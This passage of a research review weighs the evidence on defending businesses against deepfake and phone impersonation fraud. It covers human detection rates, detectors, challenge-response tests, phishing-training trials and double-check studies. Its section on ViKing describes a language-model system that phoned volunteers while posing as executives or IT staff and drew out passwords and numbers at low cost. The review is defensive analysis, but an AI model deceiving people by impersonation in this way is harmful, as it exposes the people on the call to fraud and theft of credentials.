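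Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), participants judging videos with sound averaged 78% confidence but only 66% accuracy. Warning participants beforehand about the typical flaws in fakes and the harm fakes can do seemed to raise their confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

### Voices the listener knows

Most of these listeners had never heard the speaker before. An assistant who has worked for the same director for ten years should be better at recognizing a fake of the director's voice, so these tests may underestimate how well such an employee would do.

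There is little evidence that knowing a person helps people detect fakes of their voice or face. Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers cloned the voice of a university professor whom the participants knew. Participants recognized the clone as fake in only 37% of cases. They could choose among five answers, including "no idea", so this result should not be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. In the experiment by Arisoy and colleagues, familiar faces gave viewers no advantage. People accepted 32% of fakes of familiar celebrities as real, compared with 27% of all fakes.

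*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* reports how 47 people rated clones and real recordings of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or about the same, whereas strangers tended to prefer the clones. People who know a voice well therefore seem to notice when a copy is slightly off. But rating a voice as less trustworthy doesn't mean recognising it as fake, and an employee may put a slightly odd voice down to a cold or a bad line.

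### Why an announced test flatters people

Participants in most of these experiments know that some recordings are fake, and their only task is to find them. A clerk who answers the phone at work is thinking about the invoice and has probably never knowingly heard a voice clone on a business call. The clerk also risks offending a real director by wrongly treating a call as fake, a risk that volunteers in an experiment don't face.

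Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested whether people notice a deepfake when they haven't been warned about one. They showed British adults five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise and asked afterwards whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. In one group all five videos were real, and 34.1% said yes. In another group one video was a high-quality fake, and 32.9% said yes. The fake had no detectable effect on how often people reported something odd.

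The researchers told a third group that at least one video was fake. Only 21.6% selected the fake and no other video, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one video at random. The warning also made people suspicious of real videos, and nearly half of the group selected more than one video.

The experiment does not measure how much a warning helps, because the warned and unwarned groups answered different questions. The pair test by Barrington and colleagues is closer to an unannounced call in that its listeners didn't know clones were involved. But they were concentrating on who was speaking, which a busy clerk may not do.

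Distraction alone may impair detection less than expected. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders, and their accuracy at telling the voices apart did not generally fall. They did better when related news footage accompanied the audio. All 30 knew they were looking for fakes, so the experiment did not test distracted people who have no reason to suspect one.

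Laboratory tests make detection harder in some ways. A real employee can ask questions, knows what the director normally asks for, and may listen for ten minutes instead of five seconds. But a telephone line removes much of the detail that volunteers can hear in a clean audio file. A laboratory score of 64% therefore doesn't reliably predict how well accounts staff would do. The strongest reason to expect a lower score from them is that they aren't looking for a fake.

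### Live calls from an AI system

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested voice phishing, or "vishing", in live calls instead of recordings. The researchers built ViKing, which connects a language model to speech recognition, a speech generator and a phone line, and had it call 240 volunteers. They estimated that an attacker would pay about $0.39 per call.

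Each volunteer played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls, two of them harmless. In the third, ViKing posed as a partner company's chief executive, an IT specialist or someone from human resources, and tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. All the information was fictitious, and the volunteers didn't know that the callers were AI.

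The researchers gave successive groups of 60 increasingly explicit instructions. Each row below adds to the one before it.

| Instructions before the calls | Gave away the information |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Examples of what counts as sensitive | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| The company has already suffered such phone attacks | 20 of 60 (33%) |

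Disclosure fell by more than half from the first group to the last. The final alert about past attacks added little beyond the list of examples, as the difference was only three people and could easily be chance. The instructions told people what not to disclose, rather than how to recognize synthetic speech, so an employee can follow them however good the voice is.

Afterwards the researchers revealed that the callers were AI. About 82% of the volunteers said they had realized this at once or after a few exchanges, and many mentioned odd speech or delays before replies. Yet 52% had given away the information. If their answers were accurate, at least 81 of the 240 did both. Some may have exaggerated once they knew the truth, and others may have noticed the AI only on a harmless call. Still, many people seem to have given the password to a caller they thought was a machine.

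A company may use an automated caller for honest reasons, so a synthetic voice is evidence of fraud only if it claims to be a specific person. ViKing used stock voices and impersonated people whom the volunteers had never heard. The results therefore apply to calls from a fake IT specialist, and much less to calls from a fake boss whose voice the employee knows.

Of the 116 volunteers who withheld the information, 48 offered to transfer ViKing's call to a colleague or asked it to email the company's general address. ViKing hung up after either response, and neither required the volunteers to decide whether the voice was real.

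It is hard to know how far the percentages apply to a real finance department. The volunteers had no job or money at stake and might have been more careful with a real password, but they also had no boss pressuring them. The difference between the groups is more informative than the 33% or the 77%, though the researchers weakened that comparison by running the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random.

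In a later experiment, *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers cloned the voices of participants' relatives and friends and placed scam calls that appeared to come from those people's own numbers. The calls were highly persuasive, and code words were the only immediate defence participants could think of. The study had only 14 participants, in seven pairs, and the researchers described reactions without estimating a success rate. Family emergencies also differ from supplier payments, but a fraudster impersonating an executive would use the same combination of a known voice and a known number.

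### Software that listens for fakes

Barrington and colleagues say that forensic tools already beat people at some of these distinctions, but that most analyse a recording afterwards rather than a call in progress. They call for better real-time tools. Farid has an interest in this as co-founder of GetReal Labs, which develops detection technology.

Detectors tend to do well on fakes that resemble their training material and worse on others. The benchmark Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item, where 0.5 is guessing. Open-source detectors scored 48% lower on audio and 50% lower on video than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts, who have time and specialist tools that a clerk on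 the phone does not.

A company buying a detector should ask for results on recent fakes sent through an ordinary phone or video connection, because a score from the vendor's own laboratory is weak evidence of how well it works in practice.

### Asking the caller to do something difficult

The person taking the call can try to make the software fail by using a challenge-response test, in which the caller has to do something that is easy for a human but hard for a generator to reproduce live.

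GOTCHA, a 2022 proposal for video calls, asks callers to do things such as turn their head or cover part of their face with a hand. Its eight challenges visibly degraded the fakes of the time. Human judges detected the fakes with an AUC of 0.886, and an automated scorer with 0.801. PITCH, a 2024 version for telephone calls, asks callers to make sounds such as a whisper. Software using these challenges detected fake voices with an AUC of 0.887. On a harder selection of recordings, people were right 72.6% of the time alone and 84.5% with the software's help.

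These results are much better than those for passive listening, but they cover generators from 2022 to 2024. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) lists several systems suited to live use, including FaceFusion, which swaps faces and matches lip movements in real time, and VASA-1, which animates a face from audio and can control its gaze and emotion. A company using a fixed list of challenges would have to keep testing it against new software, because a challenge stops working once generators can pass it.

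It is also awkward to ask the finance director to whisper or to put a hand in front of their face, and an impostor can refuse and blame a bad connection. A personal question, like the one that exposed an impostor at Ferrari, doesn't depend on the generator's weaknesses, so it should stay effective for longer.

### What a 5% false alarm rate means

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a finance department takes 100 calls every working day, and one call in 10,000 is fake. Its detector catches every fake and wrongly flags only 5% of genuine calls, which is far better than the listeners above did. It would still flag about 500 genuine calls for every fake one.

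Over 100 working days, the department takes 10,000 calls, one of which is fake. The detector catches the fake call but also flags about 500 of the 9,999 genuine ones, so staff get about five false alarms a day. The chance that any given alarm is real is about 1 in 501, or 0.2%.

Lewis and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to make the same point about fake videos. If h is the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and π the share of calls that are fake, then

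chance that an alarm is real = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π)).

Barrington and colleagues measured an h of 0.608 and an f of 0.326 for human listeners. An employee with those rates would doubt about 33 genuine callers a day, and only about one suspicion in 5,400 would be right. Staff would soon learn to ignore their suspicions.

Even if a detector caught every fake, it could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine call in 10,000 for half its alarms to be real. It is more practical to use the detector only on risky calls. If one in 100 calls asking for a change of bank details is fake, about one alarm in six will be real at the same 5% false alarm rate, which is enough to justify acting on them. But the company should be calling back to check all 100 requests anyway. If staff start to skip the callback when the detector raises no alarm, every fake it misses will get through.

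## Field experiments on staff training

Researchers have tested training on more employees, and in better experiments, than any other control against impersonation fraud. Nearly all of these experiments concern phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link, enter a password or run a file. In the largest randomized trials, training lowered the share of staff who clicked by about two percentage points at best, and in one trial the trained employees did worse. None of the trials measured whether employees phoned the supplier before paying.

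Employers may train staff to spot fakes, to follow a procedure whether or not they suspect one, or to report attacks quickly so that the company can warn others. The phishing trials mostly test whether people spot fakes, which is the skill that a good voice clone undermines most.

### A trial in which training backfired

In a phishing test, an employer sends staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and records who clicks. Many employers add "embedded training", in which anyone who falls for a test immediately sees a web page explaining the mistake and how to avoid it.

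In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tested training pages on 14,733 employees of a large company with logistics, finance, transport and IT businesses. Each employee received eight test emails over 15 months. The company randomly chose half the employees to see a training page whenever they fell for a test, and the other half saw no training.

The half with training clicked 3,593 times and the half without it 3,087 times. Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the click rates were roughly 6.1% and 5.2%. The half with training also took 27% more dangerous actions, such as typing a password into the fake website.

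The most likely explanation is that some employees misunderstood the page. Among those who remembered it in a later questionnaire, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. They may have thought a security system had caught a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is an informed guess. Employees could also close the page without reading it, so the trial didn't measure the effect of studying it.

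### Lessons or reminders

A few years later, some of the same researchers tried to find out which part of embedded training, if any, is effective. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 4,554 employees of a Swiss company into nine groups and sent them three test emails over six weeks. After a failure, some employees saw the training page at once and some got a link to it the next morning. Others got only an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training. The control group received nothing after a failure.

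The table covers employees who failed at least one test by taking a dangerous action, and gives the share who went on to fail more.

| What happened after a failure | Employees | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training page the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

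All three interventions worked better than no intervention, and each difference was statistically significant. But the numbers are small. Ten people in the control group failed all three tests, compared with one in the group that saw the page immediately.

The training page did no better than the warning email, which taught nothing about phishing. Lain and Jost's team concluded that employees benefit from the reminder but hardly at all from the lesson. Their 25 interviews support this. Almost nobody had gone through the page, and those who had gone through it said they already knew the advice. The interviewees had fallen for the emails because they were busy or not thinking about phishing. The manager's name on the warning email may also have helped, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the reminder.

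Mandatory training made no significant difference to employees who had already failed twice. Another group, who could win a box of chocolates for reporting a test email, reported no more than anyone else. One interviewee objected to rewarding people for doing the right thing.

If training works by reminding staff, the timing of the reminder should matter a lot. A company could put a reminder on the screen where clerks change a supplier's bank details, telling them to phone the stored number first. Clerks would then see it when they make the decision rather than three weeks earlier. Nobody in these trials tested this, but it seems more likely to help than a longer training page.

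### Larger trials at a hospital and a financial firm

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Staff received one test email a month for eight months. Four randomly chosen groups saw different training pages when they clicked, and a control group saw only an error message.

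Trained employees were 9.5% less likely than the control group to fail a test (95% confidence interval about 5% to 14%), an average difference of 1.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that embedded training can help a little. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over to payment fraud. If it did, training would prevent about one in ten of the frauds that now succeed.

The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Training made practically no difference to the vacation email, which was the most persuasive message. Between 29.9% and 32.0% of people in the four trained groups clicked on it, compared with 31.0% in the control group. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

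One reason for the small effect is that people didn't read the pages. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The hospital also required every employee to take a yearly online security course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. But Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the course and how often they clicked. If the course had helped for even a few months, employees who had just taken it should have clicked less.

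Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied mandatory training among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. One group watched lectures and took a quiz, a second also did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training until after the test. Each person then received one test email within three months.

| Group | Employees | Clicked | Reported the email |
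|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lectures | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of the differences was significant, but the title is too strong because the control group was so small. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points fewer clicks with training to 3.5 points more. The trial therefore rules out a large effect but not a small one such as the benefit seen at the hospital, which is well within that range.

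Rozema and Davis also graded each email for difficulty on a scale published by NIST. Click rates rose from 7.0% on easy emails to 15.0% on hard ones. Relative to no training, training did nine to ten percentage points better on hard emails than on easy ones. This pattern would usually count as significant (p = 0.014), but the researchers count the hypothesis as unsupported. Caution seems right, because few people in the control group can have received a hard email, and at the hospital training made the least difference on the email that fooled the most people.

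An earlier poster from the same project, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), shows how a smaller sample can mislead. Rozema and Davis found that interactive training increased reporting by 37% compared with the control group, in a sample that the abstract gives as about 4,000. In the full sample, the increase was about 11%, from 8.9% to 9.9%, and could easily be chance.

### Why other studies find large benefits

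Much of the research supports training. Ho and colleagues describe many laboratory experiments in which people got better at identifying phishing after a lesson, and several workplace studies in which click rates fell over time. In their paper on the six-week trial, Lain and colleagues write that large meta-analyses are inconclusive on whether gains in knowledge make any difference.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) makes the best recent case for training. The study followed over 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company for a year. Anyone who fell for a test had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of successful attacks halved within six months.

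Training may well explain part of this improvement, but there is no way to tell how much, because everyone was in the program and there was no untrained group to compare them with. The company's test emails also varied greatly, and the share of recipients they fooled ranged from none to 36%. Most staff take a compulsory vacation in July and August, when, as Tóth and colleagues acknowledge, responses may drop for reasons unrelated to training.

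If an employer tested its staff in January with the hospital's vacation email and in June with its email about a compromised login account, which fooled 1.85% of recipients, the click rate would fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. Training vendors advertise falling click rates, but a customer can't interpret them without knowing how hard the emails were to spot and how a comparable untrained group did. Rozema and Davis also point out that a company with a target click rate of, say, 2% can meet it by sending emails that are easy to spot.

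Company records can mislead even when the emails don't change, because only people who click receive embedded training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 test campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. This gap does not measure the harm done by the training page, partly because some people are more likely to click whatever they have been shown. After allowing for such differences, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

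Hydari and colleagues also found that this increase largely disappeared when the page made an emotional appeal, offered a rule of thumb or urged people to report. This is encouraging, but each page came with its own test email. With only 17 campaigns, it is hard to tell whether the page helped or the next test email happened to be easy.

Interactive training showed some promise at the hospital, where employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who started one and didn't finish. Ho and colleagues argue that this is probably not just because more careful people finished the lesson, since people who finished the plain pages did no better. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because employees had to answer every question to finish the interactive lesson, which may have selected an unusually conscientious group. The financial firm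 assigned its interactive exercises at random and made them compulsory. Its two trained groups, with about 6,000 people each, had nearly identical click rates. Those exercises came before the test rather than after a mistake, but the result still makes a large benefit from interactivity less likely.

Forgetting could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Ho and colleagues cite experiments in which scores on security quizzes returned to their old level after four or five months, and one in which the benefit vanished after a month. The workplace trials roughly fit this pattern. Training helped when the tests came about two weeks apart, helped slightly when they came monthly, and failed when employees received eight emails in 15 months. The trials differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence at most. Still, a company that relies on an annual course should expect little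 benefit from it for most of the year.

### Email warnings and staff reports

Two measures that don't require people to learn anything had better results in the 15-month trial. For two thirds of the participants, again chosen at random, the company added a warning to the top of test emails. The warning was either a short note that the message looked suspicious or a longer one that listed reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address.

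| Warning on the test email | Clicks | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 893 |

With groups of about equal size, warnings cut both clicks and dangerous actions by roughly two thirds, a much larger effect than training had in any of these trials. The detailed warning was not significantly better than the short one. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice. The company put these warnings only on its test emails, so staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. A real filter would also flag legitimate messages, and people get used to warnings that are usually wrong.

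A warning also depends on software detecting something suspicious. The software might flag a payment request from an address that closely resembles the chief executive's. It may detect nothing when a criminal writes from a supplier's real account, as in the $80,000 example, and an ordinary phone call comes with no warning banner.

Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and staff kept using it throughout the 15 months. About 10% of the reports of test emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated from these rates that if criminals emailed 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and the first report would probably come within five minutes. Employees' reports were correct 68% of the time. Software sorted most of them, so the IT department examined only about 1.5 a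 day by hand. Employees who heard back that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more.

At the financial firm, 17 test emails drew both clicks and reports. For nine of them, the first report came before the first click. Rozema and Davis found no significant evidence that training made a report more likely to come first.

Reporting is an excellent defense against mass phishing because one alert employee can protect hundreds of others. It helps less against payment fraud, because a criminal who has studied the company may write only to the clerk who handles transfers, so no colleague sees the message. Fast reporting is still useful if the criminal tries several subsidiaries in turn, or if the clerk becomes suspicious minutes after paying, while the bank can still attempt a recall. For that purpose, teaching staff to report their own mistakes without fear is better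 than training them to spot fakes. In the 15-month trial, 6% of the untrained employees who had taken a dangerous action reported the email immediately afterward.

### Telephone calls to university staff

The recipient of an email can take time or ask a colleague before responding. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson point out that a caller keeps the victim in a live conversation, under pressure to answer at once. Results from email may therefore not apply to phone calls, where the evidence is much more limited.

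*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) reports the closest experiment. Four students phoned 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, told them that their computers were sending out spam, and asked them to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. One or two weeks earlier, some departments had received a leaflet about telephone scams and a card holder printed with "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

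| Warning before the call | Employees | Ran the program |
|---|---|---|
| None, or none remembered | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (55%) |

The warning appeared to work very well for a week and to have worn off completely after two. People often cite the experiment for this, but it is weak evidence because each warned group had only 11 people, and a few different decisions would erase the pattern. In the published tests, the chance of differences this large if the warning had done nothing was 2% to 3%. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 6% for each comparison.

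The grouping is a more serious weakness. The researchers chose departments at random, but moved anyone who could not recall the leaflet into the unwarned group. People who remember a leaflet about scams may be more careful than people who don't, so the groups were no longer properly random. The two-week result is still rather striking, because all six people who ran the program did so despite remembering the warning. This fits the view from the email trials that the problem isn't a lack of knowledge.

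Some of the same researchers had found a similar benefit face to face. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, strangers visited 118 employees in their offices and asked them to hand over their keys. Bullée and colleagues report that a leaflet and a reminder significantly reduced the number who complied. According to CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, an article on this research, one round of awareness training is not enough, but constantly repeating the same message doesn't work either. The second claim seems to conflict with the Swiss finding that periodic reminders help, though reminders may work while people still notice them.

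Any such training should cover caller ID. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* describes ten telephone phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university, in which a faked number significantly increased the share who gave away their social security number. The experiments didn't test whether training could make the attack less effective.

### Training people to make the callback

None of these callers imitated someone the employee knew, and none asked for a payment. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether training stops staff from paying after a cloned-voice call or a fake video meeting. The table shows what the existing studies counted.

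| Study | Outcome counted | Aim of training tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | Clicks, dangerous actions, reports | Spotting fakes; the reporting button was a separate measure |
| Lain and colleagues, six weeks | Clicks, dangerous actions, reports | Spotting fakes; rewards aimed at reporting |
| Ho and colleagues | Clicks | Spotting fakes |
| Rozema and Davis | Clicks, reports and their timing | Spotting fakes and reporting quickly |
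| Tóth and colleagues | Unsafe responses to test emails | Spotting fakes |
| Hydari and colleagues | Clicks, reports | Spotting fakes and reporting |
| Bullée and colleagues | Running a program for a caller | Mostly spotting scams; the card also said to verify |

The missing training aim, following a payment procedure, matters most for callbacks. Training may work better for this aim, because a clerk who applies a rule to every change of bank details doesn't have to judge which requests are suspicious. The volunteers who took ViKing's automated calls also disclosed less when their instructions were more explicit, but a busy clerk can forget a rule as easily as a warning.

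Testing this with fake attacks is awkward. The company in the 15-month trial cancelled a planned ninth test email, which imitated a fraudulent request from the chief executive, because it caused unwanted confusion. *KnowBe4 combats voice-based threats with simulated vishing* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) reports that KnowBe4, which supplied the hospital's annual course, launched a commercial product for simulated phone calls in August 2026. Employers can use custom audio and receive a "Vish-prone Percentage" for their staff, according to KnowBe4's *The Workforce Has a Blind Spot, and It’s Ringing*. This score will have the same defects as email click rates unless the employer keeps the calls equally difficult and leaves some staff untrained for comparison.

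Companies could learn more from requests they already receive. When a supplier genuinely changes its bank details, the company can check whether the clerk made the callback, without deceiving anyone. A company could train half its payment teams, chosen at random, and use call logs to compare how often trained and untrained teams make the callback. If the rate without training is 70%, the company would need roughly 120 requests in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 85%, and more if a few clerks handle most of the requests. This would measure behavior only under ordinary conditions. A simulated fraud call would also be needed to test whether clerks still make the callback when the finance director's voice tells them not to bother.

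## Experiments on second checkers and on orders given by telephone

No controlled trial appears to have tested whether dual authorization, which requires a second person to approve a payment, reduces payment fraud. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before a patient receives it, and from laboratory studies of shared responsibility. Researchers have also tested whether nurses obey an improper order from a doctor on the telephone, a situation much like that of a clerk who gets a call from a supposed executive.

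Dual authorization also serves an older purpose, which is to guard against theft by employees. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office says in *Segregation of duties* that splitting a task among several employees "targets internal fraud". An honest second person makes theft harder because a clerk who wants to steal then needs an accomplice, but that person's honesty alone does not stop a criminal who has fooled the clerk.

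### Two nurses checking one medicine

In an independent double-check, each nurse verifies the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. In what researchers call a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, and the second may then see what they expected. A payment approver's check is also primed when the clerk says, "I've confirmed the new account with the supplier."

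Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in 2016. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses. The policy included a flow chart and an instruction not to share details that might influence the checker.

| What the nurses did when policy required an independent check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
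| Prompted check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The double-checks made no measurable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors of timing. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independence helps.

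Compliance with double-checking was above 90% when measured by how often a second nurse took part, but only 1% when measured by how often the check was carried out as written. A company can likewise overestimate compliance with dual authorization if it counts the approvals in its payment system. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, found a similar gap, with participants performing a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

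For the other 1,577 doses in Sydney, nurses could decide whether to ask for a double-check, and they did so for 416. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with these voluntary checks and 37 per 100 without them, a statistically significant difference after adjustment. Nearly all the voluntary checks were prompted too. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because she is unsure pays more attention to the answer. But the doses nurses chose to double-check may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure.

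In a systematic review of 13 hospital studies, Koyama and colleagues (2020) found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. They rated only three of the studies as good. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant effect, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the procedure. Some of the weaker studies were biased in favor of double-checking. In an insulin trial, for example, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records for errors in the other group. People tend to under-report their mistakes, which favored double-checking, but the benefit was still no longer significant once the analysis allowed for each nurse giving many injections.

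*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* is a reply from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organization. The institute accepts that there are few high-quality studies of independent checks but still recommends using them selectively. Its position is reasonable, since most of the studies didn't separate independent checks from prompted ones, but it is based largely on judgement.

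### Planted errors

Researchers can learn more by planting errors, because they then know which ones the checkers missed. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted both a wrong drug and a wrong dose. Some pairs handled a medicine that required a double-check, and the others handled one that did not.

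All the pairs in the double-check group noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% in the single-check group. Only 33% of the double-check group caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-check group, and that difference could be chance. The two groups handled different medicines, insulin and midazolam, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. Koyama and colleagues add that independent checks in this trial caught both errors more often than prompted checks did, and that some junior nurses did not correct a senior colleague's mistake.

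A false account number is probably more like the wrong dose than the wrong drug, because it looks like any other account number and matches the forged invoice.

A more recent trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), tested independent checks directly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through simulations with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes double-checking independently, in randomized order. The last column below shows what two nurses would catch if each did as well as a nurse checking alone and their misses were independent.

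| Nurses | Caught by one nurse | Caught by a pair | Expected from two independent nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

So a second nurse helped overall, but only about half as much as if the two nurses' misses had been independent. In the correlation formula for two approvers, the result for all nurses corresponds to an r of about 0.5. It would be wrong to use that number for a finance department, but it suggests that people's misses can overlap a good deal even when they are told to check separately.

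Overlapping misses can't be the whole explanation. If each nurse in a pair checked as well as she did alone, the pair could not catch fewer errors than one nurse. The less experienced nurses did slightly worse in pairs, though that drop could be chance. A more direct sign of reduced effort is that these nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists use the term social loafing for people's tendency to try less hard when they share a task.

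### When two people share the responsibility

In a dual authorization, social loafing could make the clerk less careful because someone else will check the payment, and the approver less careful because the clerk already has.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments on how to prevent this. Participants did several tasks at once, including watching an automated system for failures, which some did alone and others shared with a partner. Those who shared it and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, these teams did no better than one person.

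When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the team then had an advantage. A company could copy this cheaply by reviewing a sample of payments and telling each approver which checks they personally made or missed. Nobody has tested this on approvers, but it addresses a cause of failure that a third or fourth signature might make worse.

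Economists have used laboratory bribery games to test the "four-eyes principle", the rule that two people must make a decision together. Typically, one player can offer a bribe and another, acting as an official, can accept it and do a favor in return. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that the principle increased corrupt behavior. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. This had no effect when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced it.

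These games give reason to doubt that a second decision-maker always restrains the first, but they are much weaker evidence about impersonation fraud. A player who takes a bribe knowingly gains from it, while an approver who releases a payment to a false supplier gains nothing and believes the payment is genuine.

### Obeying a doctor on the telephone

In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment in which a man telephoned nurses on hospital wards. He said he was a doctor, gave a name they didn't know, and told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The maximum daily dose on the label was 10 milligrams. Hospital rules barred nurses from acting on such telephone orders, and the wards had not approved the drug. The pills were harmless, and an observer stopped the nurses before they reached the patient.

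Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the drug. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. Companies should therefore be wary of surveys in which staff say they would challenge a suspicious call from the chief executive.

In later interviews, the nurses explained that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when nurses didn't obey. Breaking the written rule was normal. A finance department has the same problem if its real executives sometimes request urgent payments by phone and expect staff to skip the callback. A clerk there has no reason to find the same request strange when it comes from a criminal.

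Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried to repeat the experiment in 1977 under conditions they considered more realistic, and most of the nurses refused. The count of refusals below comes from *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student notes on Get Revising.

| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Unfamiliar | Valium, which the nurses knew |
| Could the nurses consult colleagues? | No | Yes |
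| Nurses who obeyed | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain because the researchers changed at least two things at once. Simply Psychology emphasizes the nurses' knowledge of the drug. A nurse who knew what an overdose of Valium could do could give the doctor a reason for refusing. JoVE's *Obedience*, a teaching resource, instead credits the chance to discuss the order with others. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the eleven years between the experiments.

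About half of the nurses who obeyed in 1966 said they had noticed that the dose was too high. Similarly, some volunteers gave information to ViKing's automated caller while believing it was a machine. Payment fraud may follow the same pattern. Eftsure's *When instinct isn't enough* describes a January 2026 survey of 1,126 employees, managers and business owners by the Australian bank CommBank. Among employees who had lost money to a workplace scam, 42% said they had felt suspicious at the time. Some of them may have remembered more suspicion than they felt, and Eftsure sells protection against payment fraud. Still, if many victims do have doubts, making it easier to act on those doubts could prevent more losses than teaching people to be more suspicious.

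Teaching staff about the psychology of obedience may not be enough. JoVE cites later research suggesting that people who know about social pressure don't necessarily resist it better. It also cites a study in which nurses who refused an order had a stronger sense of personal responsibility than those who complied. This fits the monitoring experiment, in which people worked harder when they expected to answer for their own results.

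### Applying this to payments

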